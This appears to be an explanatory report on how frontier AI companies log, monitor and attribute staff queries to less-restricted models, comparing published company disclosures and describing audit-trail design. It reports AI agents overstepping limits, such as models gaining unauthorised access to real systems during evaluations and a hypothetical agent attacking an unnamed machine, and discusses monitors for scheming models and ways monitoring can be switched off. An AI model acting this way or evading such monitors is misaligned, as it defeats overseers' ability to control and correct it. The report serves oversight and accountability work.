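# Logging, audit trails and accountability for staff queries to frontier AI models

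## Less-restricted models inside AI companies and why records of their use matter

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their employees and contractors also use these models to write code, analyse experiments and build the next model. A staff query is any prompt, tool call (a request that has the model operate another program) or agent task (a job the model works through over many steps with little supervision) that one of them sends to a company model. Some staff queries go to a less-restricted model, meaning a model, or a way of accessing one, with fewer misuse safeguards than the public version.

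A log is the stored record of staff queries and related events, such as logins, the files the model opened and its replies. An audit trail is a log that is complete and protected enough for a reviewer to reconstruct who did what, and when. A record that leaves out the user's name, or that the user can edit, is still a log, but nobody could use it to settle a dispute.

### What staff can reach and customers cannot

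Internal deployment means making a model available for use only inside the company that developed it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) give a detailed early account in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They examine the system itself, who may use it, and what for. Access might extend to the whole company, including contractors, to chosen teams only, or to a handful of people such as the chief executive and the board. They expect little or no meaningful oversight in the last case. Uses range from quick personal questions to a "virtual worker" that takes over whole projects, and other AI systems may be among the users. They say much of this is speculation because companies publish so little about what they run internally.

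They are firmer about helpful-only models, and describe experiments with them as current industry practice. A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions without the usual training to refuse harmful ones. Kwon and Casper (2026) also write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that frontier companies often use these models for research and development.

AI companies have good reasons to keep less-restricted models. Evaluators testing what a model could do if misused need a version that does not refuse, because refusals hide its abilities. Safety teams use less-restricted models to generate harmful text for training and testing safeguards, and security engineers use them to look for flaws in the company's own software.

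Besides removing refusals, companies can loosen a model by exempting chosen accounts from their misuse classifiers. These are separate models that read the traffic and block, for example, requests for help with a biological weapon. Anthropic disclosed in a report on its safeguards that it gives some users access to models whose output the classifiers do not restrict. The company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, describes the people with exemptions only as "trusted users", which could include both staff and customers.

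Staff also get models before the public does. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Employees may even start using a model before the company has finished testing it. Anthropic wrote in a July 2026 goal, since retired and archived under *Previous goals*, that its Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" permit temporary internal use of a new model before the audit of its behaviour is complete.

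In Kwon and Casper's comparison, customers get metered and logged access through a fixed interface, while staff may be able to rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before any user's message) and connect the model to other systems. The model that staff use may also have credentials to read private code or launch training runs. Kwon and Casper describe only customer access as logged, but they do not show that staff access goes unrecorded, and companies have published little about whether it is recorded.

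They explain the looser rules by saying that the company controls the environment and its users are employees, whereas a public service deals with anonymous strangers. That seems reasonable, but only if the company knows which employee sent each query, since knowing that some employee sent it is only a little better than anonymity.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internal deployment differently. It includes any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining the training infrastructure, even if customers can also buy it. Neither definition fully covers staff misuse. An engineer who reaches the public model through an account exempt from classifiers is not using an internal-only model and may not be doing privileged work, yet could do the same damage. Companies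 therefore have to base their record-keeping on the access staff have, however the model is classified.

### What an insider could do

An insider is a person with authorised access who may misuse it, so the term covers almost all staff and does not imply wrongdoing. Stix and colleagues discuss insider misuse only in a footnote, because their primer concentrates on loss of control over AI systems and on concentration of power. The footnote describes a "rogue employee" who might misuse the internal system directly, abuse a next-generation model for private purposes, or tamper with the training of its successors so that later models stay loyal to that employee.

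The safeguards that staff can bypass with permission exist mainly to prevent the use of models for weapons and hacking. Anthropic says that its most powerful models, as of February 2026, could significantly help people with only basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons. Classifiers guard against this when the public uses the models, but not when an employee has an exemption. Records of that employee's use, if somebody reads them, are then one of the few protections left.

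Misuse for private gain is harder to detect. An employee could use an unreleased model to trade shares or run a side business, and most of the queries would look like ordinary office work. Stix and colleagues describe a worse variant, in which an employee who controls the system prompt instructs a shared model to always act in that employee's interest. Reviewers would rarely catch either by reading single queries, but they might by comparing a person's use over months with that person's job.

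The secrets at risk of theft include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training methods and unpublished results. A model with access to the company's code could gather and summarise in an afternoon what a thief would otherwise need weeks to collect. A log of staff queries helps only with theft or tampering with training runs that is done through the model. If someone copies files directly, any traces will be in other systems.

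The remaining worry is that company leaders might gather power for themselves by using a powerful model that few others can access. Someone would have to be willing to read their queries.

Stix and colleagues offer all of these as hypothetical examples, so the argument for keeping records rests on how plausible and severe the harms are, not on a count of incidents. Much of the expected benefit would be deterrence, which leaves little evidence. Charnock and colleagues cite an older finding that employees tend to perform better when they anticipate an audit. This is weak support, because performing well at work is quite different from refraining from theft or sabotage, but it does suggest that staff have to know the log exists and believe that somebody looks at it.

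### From a record to a consequence

People often use "monitoring" for several separate activities. The post *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, which called on companies to log all internal use of their frontier models, uses the word to cover logging, analysis and enforcement. When a company announces that it monitors staff use, outsiders can't tell which of these it means.

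Logging means that the company stores each query, the reply and the surrounding events. Monitoring means searching those records, or live traffic, for signs of trouble, and software does most of it. Offline monitoring is automated review of logged activity afterwards, so it can identify someone who misuses a model but cannot stop the first attempt. The sampling rate is the share of logged activity that a monitor or reviewer examines. If a company samples one query in ten at random, a single bad query has a nine in ten chance of going unexamined. An alert is an item that an automated check passes to a human reviewer.

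Review begins when a reviewer reads a logged query and judges it. Attribution links the query to the person responsible for it. Accountability means that this person has to explain the query, someone with authority decides what to do about it, and the decision takes effect whoever the person is.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks a helpful-only model for exploit code, a program that breaks into other software through a flaw. The model complies, as the company trained it to do, and the company stores the exchange. If nobody searches the stored exchanges before their deletion date, the company has logging without monitoring.

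A company can monitor staff queries without anyone reviewing the results. For example, an automated check might scan the log and raise an alert that nobody opens, because the security team asks for exploits every day as part of its job and there are already several hundred similar alerts.

Suppose a reviewer opens a logged request and finds that its target is a hospital's scheduling system, which the company has no business testing. The request came through an account that forty people share, so the company can review the request but can't tell who made it.

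If the company uses individual accounts, the reviewer can identify the engineer and pass the name to the engineer's manager. The manager, who is in the middle of a product launch and has no written rule to apply, speaks to the engineer informally, records nothing and leaves their access unchanged. The company has attribution without accountability, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from the company that never searched its log.

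The same record could also clear the engineer, for example by showing that the hospital had asked for the test and that the test had been approved. Staff have their own reasons to want a complete record, although they may well dislike others reading it.

Stix and colleagues propose measures that would partly address most of these gaps. Staff would accept an internal usage policy, much as customers accept terms of service. The company would keep audit logs, and an internal oversight board could review usage daily, with "bookkeeping" thorough enough to support an audit trail and any later review. Their listed responses to a violation include automatic lockouts, which would interrupt the engineer but would not by themselves require an explanation from anyone.

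### One log, two inquiries

The log that shows who made a request, for what purpose and with whose permission can also help investigators examine what the model did. Suppose the engineer's request was legitimate, but the model, running as an agent, then tried the exploit against a machine that nobody had named. An investigator would use the same log entry to examine whether the model followed the request, exceeded it or worked against it.

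Much of the public discussion concerns the model rather than the staff who use it. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* recommends that companies search their logs for signs of scheming, which is the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. Similarly, GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes companies' worry that a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from what they intended, could exploit its access, so they have separate AI models review transcripts of its actions and send suspicious ones to human reviewers. Charnock and colleagues include staff acceptable-use policies, and the question of who has access, in their full table of things that companies should disclose. Their four priority disclosures cover interaction logging, as one of the safety mitigations, but omit both questions about staff.

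Anthropic aims to monitor its staff and its AI systems together. An earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety framework, set standards for safe use by outside users and by "internal users (i.e., our employees)". Anthropic's current Roadmap sets a target of 1 January 2027 for keeping central records of all its critical AI development activities and using AI to analyse them for concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". The target does not show what the company's records cover today.

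A system built to catch a misbehaving model can easily miss a misbehaving employee. In the exploit example, a monitor that looks for disobedience would find nothing, because the model did exactly what the engineer asked. A company worried about autonomous agents may also record long agent sessions first, although a dangerous conversation with a helpful-only model might take only four messages in a chat window. Even accurate alerts may go to researchers who study model behaviour and have neither the authority nor the training to question a colleague. Conversely, a system that profiles employees could overlook an agent that took a harmful step nobody had asked for.

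Agents also make it harder to tell who or what caused a logged event. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose whether their internal models generally run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. When a model runs for days, one staff query might produce thousands of logged actions, most of which the employee never saw. Kwon and Casper point out that an employee with the right permissions could redirect an internal system toward harm deliberately, or accidentally through a badly written prompt. An investigator can distinguish those cases from a fault in the model only if the log holds the query, the system prompt and the name of whoever last changed that prompt.

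## What AI companies have said about recording staff use

In April 2025, Steven Adler argued in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, that AI companies should monitor their own use of the models they build. The piece also ran on the forum LessWrong as *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*. Staff were using unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse safety test results, and Adler worried, based on a review of public materials, that this use was "largely unmonitored". He advised readers to assume that a company could not see all the ways its models were being used unless it specifically said otherwise.

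He compared AI companies with biology laboratories. A carmaker can test a prototype on its own campus without endangering outsiders, but a pathogen can leak from the laboratory that studies it. He considered reviewing logs afterwards the minimum, and he expected that as models improved, companies would need controls for intervening while a model was still working.

How much outsiders can infer from a company's silence depends on how strongly they would expect it to speak. A company with thorough records has some reason to advertise them, since doing so takes little effort and reassures customers and regulators. But its security team may prefer not to tell insiders exactly what it watches. Adler's rule is a sensible default for outsiders deciding how much to trust a company, but they can't use it to establish what the company was doing.

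In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published its *AI Safety Index* (2025), a scorecard of company safety practices. The institute searched for safeguards that companies had already introduced against misaligned models in internal use, and wrote "None found" for all seven companies: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. Yet xAI and Zhipu AI had told the institute in a survey that they logged all internal use. The institute wanted concrete plans, with capability thresholds and published methods, and treated general statements about monitoring as insufficient, so a company could keep complete logs and still get "None found".

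### The survey question on internal safeguards

The institute has published answers to the same question in July 2025, in November 2025 and in its summer 2026 edition. It asks which safeguards a company requires for "broad internal deployments" of frontier models, and companies can tick as many as apply:

- safeguards against misuse that operate while the model is answering, including for cyber and biological risks
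- helpful-only models restricted to staff who apply with a legitimate research need, and only for a limited time
- logs of all inputs and outputs from internal use, kept for at least 30 days
- no logging yet, but an official written plan to start once models reach a specified capability threshold
- analysis of all internal interactions for abnormal activity, including harmful use and unexpected attempts by AI systems to act in the real world
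- live monitoring that automatically edits or regenerates suspicious outputs
- none of these, or an answer in the company's own words

Three companies answered Future of Life Institute surveys about recording staff use in July 2025, and the institute's November figures add Anthropic. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) updates the answers to the middle of this year. The November entries for xAI and Z.ai (Zhipu AI's later name) are matched to the companies by the order of the columns in the institute's table.

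| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Referred to its Preparedness Framework | Same answer | Referred to its monitoring of coding agents |
| Anthropic | No survey response | A "nuanced rigorous approach" | Same answer |
| Google DeepMind | No survey response | No answer to this question | No answer to this question |
| Meta | No survey response | No survey response | No answer to this question |
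| xAI | Logging for at least 30 days | Misuse safeguards; time-limited helpful-only access | No survey response |
| Z.ai | Misuse safeguards; time-limited helpful-only access; logging for at least 30 days; analysis of all interactions; live monitoring | Time-limited helpful-only access; logging for at least 30 days | Misuse safeguards; logging for at least 30 days; analysis of all interactions; live monitoring |

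Z.ai is the only company that ticked logging every time. It dropped analysis and live monitoring from its answers in November, then restored them in 2026 but left out the restriction on helpful-only models. These changes seem more likely to reflect different people filling in the form than repeated changes to the company's security policy, but either is possible.

The change at xAI is harder to dismiss. In July 2025 xAI claimed logging as its only safeguard and said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployments. By November it claimed two other safeguards but not logging. It may have stopped requiring logs or overlooked the box, and the institute's table includes no explanation.

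In its 2025 answers, OpenAI sidestepped the question. It referred to an earlier reply, in which it said that models with "Critical" capability would need extra controls during development and that it had no such models. That reply does not show whether OpenAI kept records of staff using the models it did have. Anthropic said its safeguards depend on "product surface, classifier and harm type, and use case". That may well be accurate, but it leaves unclear whether Anthropic logs any particular query.

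A company could tick every box and still lack an audit trail, because no option covers whether log entries include a person's name or who may read them. The option on restricting helpful-only models comes closest, since a company that makes staff apply for access must at least know who has it. The question also covers only "broad" deployment, which the institute defines as many teams having access for normal use. A company could therefore answer accurately without considering an unreleased model that only one research team is testing, which falls under "development access".

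Thirty days of records would help with a complaint that arrives within a few weeks, but not with a theft of research in March that an investigator discovers in October, or with comparing a person's use over many months. The option says "at least", though, so a company that ticked it might keep its logs for years.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's most specific public statement about record-keeping is in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for what to do as its models become more dangerous. An appendix to the April 2025 version lists example safeguards against misaligned models. In one, OpenAI logs all agent actions "in an uneditable database", and automated routines later review the log for evidence of harm.

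That would provide much of an audit trail. But the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) describes the list as illustrative, and still found no public control plan at OpenAI. The framework requires strong safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model that it rates "High" for cybersecurity, but it does not require this particular safeguard. The example also covers only agent actions, not ordinary conversations with a helpful-only model.

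By June 2026 OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that one of its most capable reasoning models monitors "all standard internal coding agent deployments". The monitor reads the full conversation history, including the agent's reasoning, every message, and the tool calls and their results. It alerts the company to actions that may go against the user's intent or break internal security or compliance rules.

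One kind of alert flags an agent that departs from what the employee using it intended. The other, for broken security rules, could also expose an employee who told the agent to break them, although OpenAI does not present the system as a check on its staff. Asked about internal deployment, the company said that it becomes a concern "not because of misuse" but because a model with strong hacking skills might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company.

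In its answer, OpenAI didn't say how long it keeps the transcripts, whether the monitor also covers chat sessions or coding agents outside the "standard" deployments, or who receives the alerts. The index's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so it doesn't reflect any later changes to OpenAI's monitoring, including any made after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July.

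### Anthropic

Anthropic has published more than the other companies, and its own documents identify several of the gaps. Its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2025 said the company would write a case once AI could fully automate the work of junior AI researchers. The case would explain the most pressing risks from misaligned models and how the company had reduced them, for example through monitoring. The policy also included safe-use standards for employees. Anthropic has since moved away from specific lists of required controls, which it calls "overly rigid".

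Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, aims for an "eyes on everything" state for internal AI development. Anthropic says it will collect and centralise "logs for all critical AI-development activities". It plans to use AI to search them for security threats, for training processes or data that depart from its published principles for its models, and for "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". This is the clearest public statement by an AI company that it means to search its records for misconduct by staff. The company's Roadmap gives a target date of 1 January 2027.

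Which logs reach the central collection depends on what counts as critical AI development. Queries about a training run surely would count. But an employee who uses an unreleased model to trade shares is not developing AI, so the log of that session might never be collected. Anthropic could close this gap by defining the goal by which model staff use, whatever they use it for.

The Future of Life Institute points out that Anthropic's policy keeps some stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry, including dividing up internal access, preventing unauthorised changes to models, and enforcing the usage policy against employees "up to and including the CEO". Anthropic has therefore said what it thinks AI companies should do about their leaders' use of models, but has not promised to do it alone. It also concedes that AI systems will do much of the research and analysis behind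 its risk assessments, and that capable ones might deceive the people relying on them, a problem that would also apply to an AI that reads the logs.

According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), automated monitoring in February already covered a large majority of internal use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and people audited a small subset. A fairly small minority of employees had opted out, for example because they used Claude Code with customers' data and the monitor could not yet protect that data adequately. Allowing this is a reasonable privacy measure, but it removes a check on people who work with some of the company's most sensitive information.

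Anthropic also had automated systems that screened for misuse such as bioweapons development. It ran these "heavily but not universally" on internal traffic, so some staff queries got no such screening. The company described these systems as separate from its monitoring for sabotage by models.

The system that looks most directly for dishonest staff is the Anthropic security team's monitoring of actions on company servers and employees' devices. It is mainly meant to catch outside attackers and malicious insiders, and the company says the team could trace a detection to its source. But a harmful conversation with a model might involve no suspicious action on any machine, and the company could attribute it only if a name were attached to the query itself.

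In the same report, Anthropic says its protections for model weights do not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Good records matter most for this group, because the company does not claim that its other controls would stop them.

Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August 2026, a month after reporting that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside evaluations. In it, the company says it has since expanded offline monitoring beyond coding to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". That description does not cover ordinary conversations.

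Anthropic is also building controls to prevent employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker safeguards. These would reduce careless mistakes, but it is less clear how much they would hinder an employee who wanted the weaker safeguards, and Anthropic does not discuss that case.

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to state in each prompt which targets and actions are permitted. It has also asked them to give those limits to a monitor that alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model exceeds them. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. The written limits would help an investigator tell whether the employee or the model chose a forbidden target.

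Anthropic admits in the post that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only afterwards. The blogger thezvi (2026) adds in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company did not notice its models reaching the open internet until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past evaluations. The transcripts could have revealed the problem earlier, but Anthropic had not searched them thoroughly. The August post reports no progress towards the "eyes on everything" goal by name. thezvi also says that Anthropic's August Risk Report covers an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, so the expanded monitoring followed at least one acknowledged lapse.

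On its Transparency Hub, last updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic says that its models are behind two-party controls with "explicit per-user access validation". Access validation should establish who gained access, which is necessary for attribution, but it does not record what they then asked. On the same page, Anthropic says it offers business customers audit logs and other features that let them see how their data is handled. It therefore already supplies other employers with the kind of tool that a review of its own staff would need.

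In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had employee-level access to Anthropic's models, according to the Future of Life Institute. A company that records only its own employees' use would miss outside researchers like him, who have the same access for good research reasons.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind has mostly described monitoring as something it will do if a model becomes dangerous enough. In 2025 its Frontier Safety Framework proposed automatically monitoring a model's written reasoning once the model could undermine human control. The Future of Life Institute called this an early sketch without technical details.

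In the April 2026 version, the company says it will consider high-risk internal deployments when it assesses models capable of stealth and of recognising their own situation. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. These measures address the model's behaviour, so they would help against staff misuse only if the company also set up the monitoring to detect that misuse.

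In the 2026 survey, Google DeepMind said that it neither logs nor retains the inputs and outputs of external evaluators who test its models before release, to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic similarly uses "zero data retention" settings for outside evaluations when they are eligible. It is odd that both companies have a public position on records of outside evaluators' use, while neither gave the survey a retention period for records of employees' use.

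Meta did not answer either 2025 survey, and both editions of the index that year found no public control plan from the company. Meta's current framework promises regular assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models, with a summary for the relevant authorities where appropriate. These reports will draw on monitoring, so Meta presumably keeps some records. The Future of Life Institute quotes nothing from the framework about whether the records cover all staff or how long Meta keeps them. Meta does not promise to make the reports public.

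### xAI and the companies that have said nothing

For its 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute found no public plan from xAI for monitoring internal deployment. The company has shown some ability to trace a staff action, however. When its chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025, xAI blamed unauthorised changes by an employee. It had given a similar explanation for an earlier incident, when Grok censored some answers about Elon Musk and Donald Trump.

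Both incidents were changes to the system prompt of a public product, and millions of people could see the effects. They are weak evidence about private staff queries, where no customer would notice anything wrong. They do show that an employee can misuse privileged access to a model, so this part of the concern is no longer entirely hypothetical.

Z.ai claims more safeguards than any other company in the 2026 survey, including logging and analysing all internal use, but the institute found no public plan to support these claims. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not answer the survey, and the institute found no published plan from any of them for monitoring internal use.

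The index may have missed some of what companies have published. For example, the institute's 2026 notes on internal monitoring do not mention the Claude Code monitoring that Anthropic had described in February.

### What each company has disclosed

Adler's description is out of date for coding agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, if the companies' accounts are accurate. Neither company has shown what it was doing in April 2025, so he may have been right at the time. His advice to assume little still seems sound for conversations with less-restricted models.

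Outsiders have checked very little of this. Anthropic tested its monitor on examples of misbehaving agents supplied by the UK AI Security Institute and scholars working with Apollo Research. Those tests can show whether the monitor recognises bad behaviour, but not whether the log is complete or names the right person. Anthropic also plans to review this summer's incidents with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board and has no financial stake in the company, can request an outside review of the Risk Report. According to thezvi, it did not do so for the August edition.

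Every entry in the table below is self-reported by the company, except those marked "None found". That label means the institute found no public statement, though the company may still have a rule.

| Company | Recorded | Retained for how long | Reviewed | Tied to individuals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full sessions of standard internal coding agents | None found | Automated monitor, with alerts to the company | None found | Future of Life Institute, to June 2026 |
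| Anthropic | Most internal use of Claude Code, and most other agentic use by August 2026; all critical AI development is a goal for 2027 | None found | Automated checks, with human audits of a small subset | Access checks for each user; security team can trace detections on company systems; none found for queries | Anthropic, February 2026; Anthropic, July 2026; Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | None found | None found | Monitoring of model reasoning, if a risk assessment requires it | None found | Future of Life Institute, to June 2026 |
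| Meta | Some monitoring of internal use, extent unclear | None found | Internal-use risk reports for authorities | None found | Future of Life Institute, to June 2026 |
| xAI | All inputs and outputs in July 2025; not claimed in November 2025 | At least 30 days in July 2025 | None found | Staff apply for helpful-only access, November 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2025; Future of Life Institute, November 2025 |
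| Z.ai | All inputs and outputs | At least 30 days | Analysis of all internal interactions | Staff apply for helpful-only access, 2025; not claimed in 2026 | Future of Life Institute, November 2025; Future of Life Institute, to June 2026 |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | None found | None found | None found | None found | Future of Life Institute, to June 2026 |

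## Capturing a query and tying it to a person

No company in that table has published how it links a staff query to a named employee. Operators of other shared business software have a usual method, which an AI company could follow with a few additions. The engineer who asks a helpful-only model for exploit code can again serve as the example.

### From login to log entry

The engineer first logs in to the company's identity system, usually with a password and a hardware key. The identity system issues a token, a digital pass that carries the engineer's staff number and stops working after a few hours. It signs the token cryptographically so that other systems can spot a forgery.

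The prompt and token then go to a gateway, a server between staff and the models that is ideally the only way to reach the models. The gateway checks the token, looks up which models this person may use and with which safeguards, and either refuses the request or lets it through. It should take the name for the log from the token, because a name typed by the user or supplied by a program on their laptop could be false.

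The gateway gives each request a unique number and opens a log entry before it passes the prompt on. If the system writes the entry only after the model has answered, a crash or an interrupted session may leave no trace. An entry opened early stays in the log unfinished and shows a reviewer that something began. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a post on the site yage.ai, recommends a similar order for AI agents. An independent service would write a receipt with the task's number and the version of the settings in force before it let any request through. An automatic check would later compare what went in with what came out and treat any mismatch as a possible gap in the record.

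The model runs on other servers. It receives the prompt together with the system prompt, and its reply goes back through the gateway, which adds it to the log entry. For a chat, that completes the record. If the model makes tool calls, the work also involves a code repository, a shared server or the engineer's own laptop. Those systems may keep logs too, but an investigator can reliably match them to the query only if the logs include the request number.

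### What a useful entry holds

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of controls for federal computer systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies that audit records should establish what kind of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source and outcome, and the identity of anyone or anything involved. AI companies don't have to follow the catalogue, and it was written for ordinary software. The record of a staff query needs a few more fields, because the same words from the same person can produce very different results depending on the model and its safeguards.

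| Field | What the company loses without it |
|---|---|
| Person | It can review the query but has nobody to ask about it |
| Time | It can't match the query with other records, such as a file copy or a login from another city |
| Model version | It can't tell what the model was capable of, or test the same model again |
| Safeguard settings | It can't tell an authorised exemption from a safeguard that failed |
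| Stated purpose | It can't compare the query with the work the person had permission to do |
| Prompt | It can't tell what the person asked for, or whether the model went beyond it |
| Output | It can't tell whether the person received anything harmful |
| Tool calls | It can't tell what the model did outside the conversation |

A model's name doesn't reliably identify its version. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can keep retraining an internal system on their own data, because no release schedule forces them to settle on one version. Two engineers might use a model with the same name two weeks apart and get different behaviour, so the log entry needs an identifier for the exact weights. Even with that identifier, a company can't recover a lost reply by resending the prompt, because a model's answers to the same prompt usually vary.

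The prompt field has to include the system prompt, the earlier conversation and any attached files, because a query such as "now do the same for the second one" can't be understood on its own.

The safeguard settings affect what an investigator should do next. If the entry shows that the engineer got the exploit from a helpful-only model under a standing permission, nothing malfunctioned, and the investigator should check whether the permission covered a hospital's scheduling system. If it shows that the exploit came from the public model with every classifier switched on, the company has a faulty safeguard, and customers may be getting past it too.

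Stated purpose is the weakest field in a query log, because the person under scrutiny writes it and can simply type "security testing". It is more useful when it must refer to something a reviewer can check, such as an approved project, because a false reference is itself evidence. Anthropic (2026) still displays on its policy page security plans from October 2024, which it called non-binding. Under these plans, employees would have to give a justification and get approval before accessing model weights. The same requirement could apply to queries. In 2025, xAI and Z.ai ticked a survey option under which staff with a research need apply for access to helpful-only models. This produces one statement of purpose that may have to cover thousands of later queries.

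### Queries that the gateway never sees

Researchers often run a model directly on a cluster, a large group of linked computers with AI chips, to train it, alter it or study its internals. They load the weights with their own code, so their queries don't pass through a gateway. The cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns machines to jobs, normally records who started each job and when, but not the prompts or replies.

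Anthropic's 2024 plans included research tools that work without direct access to the weights, which would send more of this work through systems able to log it. For research that needs the weights themselves, a company could supply the code that loads the model and have that code write the log entries. For an experiment that feeds a model a hundred thousand prompts overnight, storing the file of prompts, the script and the replies, with one name and one purpose attached, would preserve most of what an investigator wants without anyone labelling each prompt by hand. For agents launched from the command line, the yage.ai post suggests adding a few lines to the launching script to log the task number, the options and the target before the agent starts.

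Shared accounts cause a different problem, because the log records the account but not the person using it. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of corporate security, describes service accounts, which belong to a piece of software and have "no human identity attached". Its examples include agents that sort incoming tickets or review code. A service account suits a program that does one thing every night, but it works badly once people can make it do something new, because the log won't show who did. NIST's catalogue includes a control that makes each person log in individually before using a shared account, so that each user can still be identified.

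An API key, a secret string that a program presents in place of a login, also isn't tied to a particular person, so a gateway can't identify the user from the key alone. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and says nobody took model weights or reached customer data. It also went back through the logs, thezvi reports, so records existed even though the first warning came from outside.

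Exemptions, such as the one Anthropic allowed staff who handle customers' data, do more damage if they cover logging as well as monitoring. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, in extracts quoted by thezvi, says that the company leaves some non-coding use out of its offline monitoring but still logs most of that use. Somebody can read those logs if a suspicion arises later, but "most" implies that some conversations were never stored and can't be reviewed. Companies should record each exemption, including who granted it, the reason and an end date. Otherwise an investigator who finds no queries for a given week can't tell whether the person was exempt or away.

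### The contractor classifiers

The same Risk Report describes a record that Anthropic lost through a single setting. AI companies pay contractors to converse with their models on human feedback platforms and judge the replies, and they use those judgments in training. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations, and outside vendors had vetted them. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the vendors could not have screened out even people in the lower of its two risk categories for chemical and biological weapons.

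The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had intended for internal use only. It switched off both the blocking and the log of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer.

NIST's catalogue tells organisations to alert named staff when logging fails. That might not have helped here, because the software followed its settings and had no error to report, and a platform full of well-behaved contractors would also have produced no flags. But some of the people on these platforms were red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke harmful replies so that the company can fix the weakness. Their work should have triggered the classifiers regularly, so eleven months without a single flag from them ought to have looked odd to anyone who was counting.

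Anthropic could look back only because it had kept the transcripts. It used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people sent during the period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts picked at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

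This is good evidence about the 62 but weaker evidence about everything else. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that, before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Yet staff read fewer than one in ten of the red-teaming transcripts the model had flagged. The Next Web does not mention anyone reading the 757 from Anthropic's own teams. An employee or red-teamer who wanted dangerous information would have had a ready explanation for asking, which is a reason to read more of both groups' transcripts.

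Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, explains Anthropic's reasoning that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. That may well be right, but one contractor could hold thirty short conversations over a month, and they would look unrelated unless somebody grouped them by person. The argument therefore depends on linking conversations to people, and the published findings give the number of transcripts, not the number of people.

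Anthropic's February Risk Report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, so nobody was looking there. The company has since raised its risk rating for this category from "very low" to "low", and says the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

The yage.ai post argues that the switch for a safeguard should never control the record of what the safeguard would have caught. It also suggests periodically feeding known bad examples into the system, so that if one passes without a flag, the company learns within days that the safeguard isn't working. Changes to the settings should also be logged. Anthropic admits that there are simple ways to disable its offline monitoring of internal use, and it withholds the details from the public version of the report. thezvi argues that turning off a monitor should at least set off a loud alarm. Such an alarm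 would have had a good chance of catching the contractor flag in May 2025.

### Agents that start other agents

This section has so far assumed that one person sends one query, but an agent can start further agents, each with its own prompts and tool calls. Agents can also do more damage than they used to. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier.

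Suppose the engineer's agent starts a helper, and the helper deletes a file. The file server's log records whatever identity the helper presented. If the helper used the engineer's login, the log shows the engineer deleting the file, and the entry is indistinguishable from one for a command the engineer typed. If the helper used a service account, the log shows the account but not the engineer.

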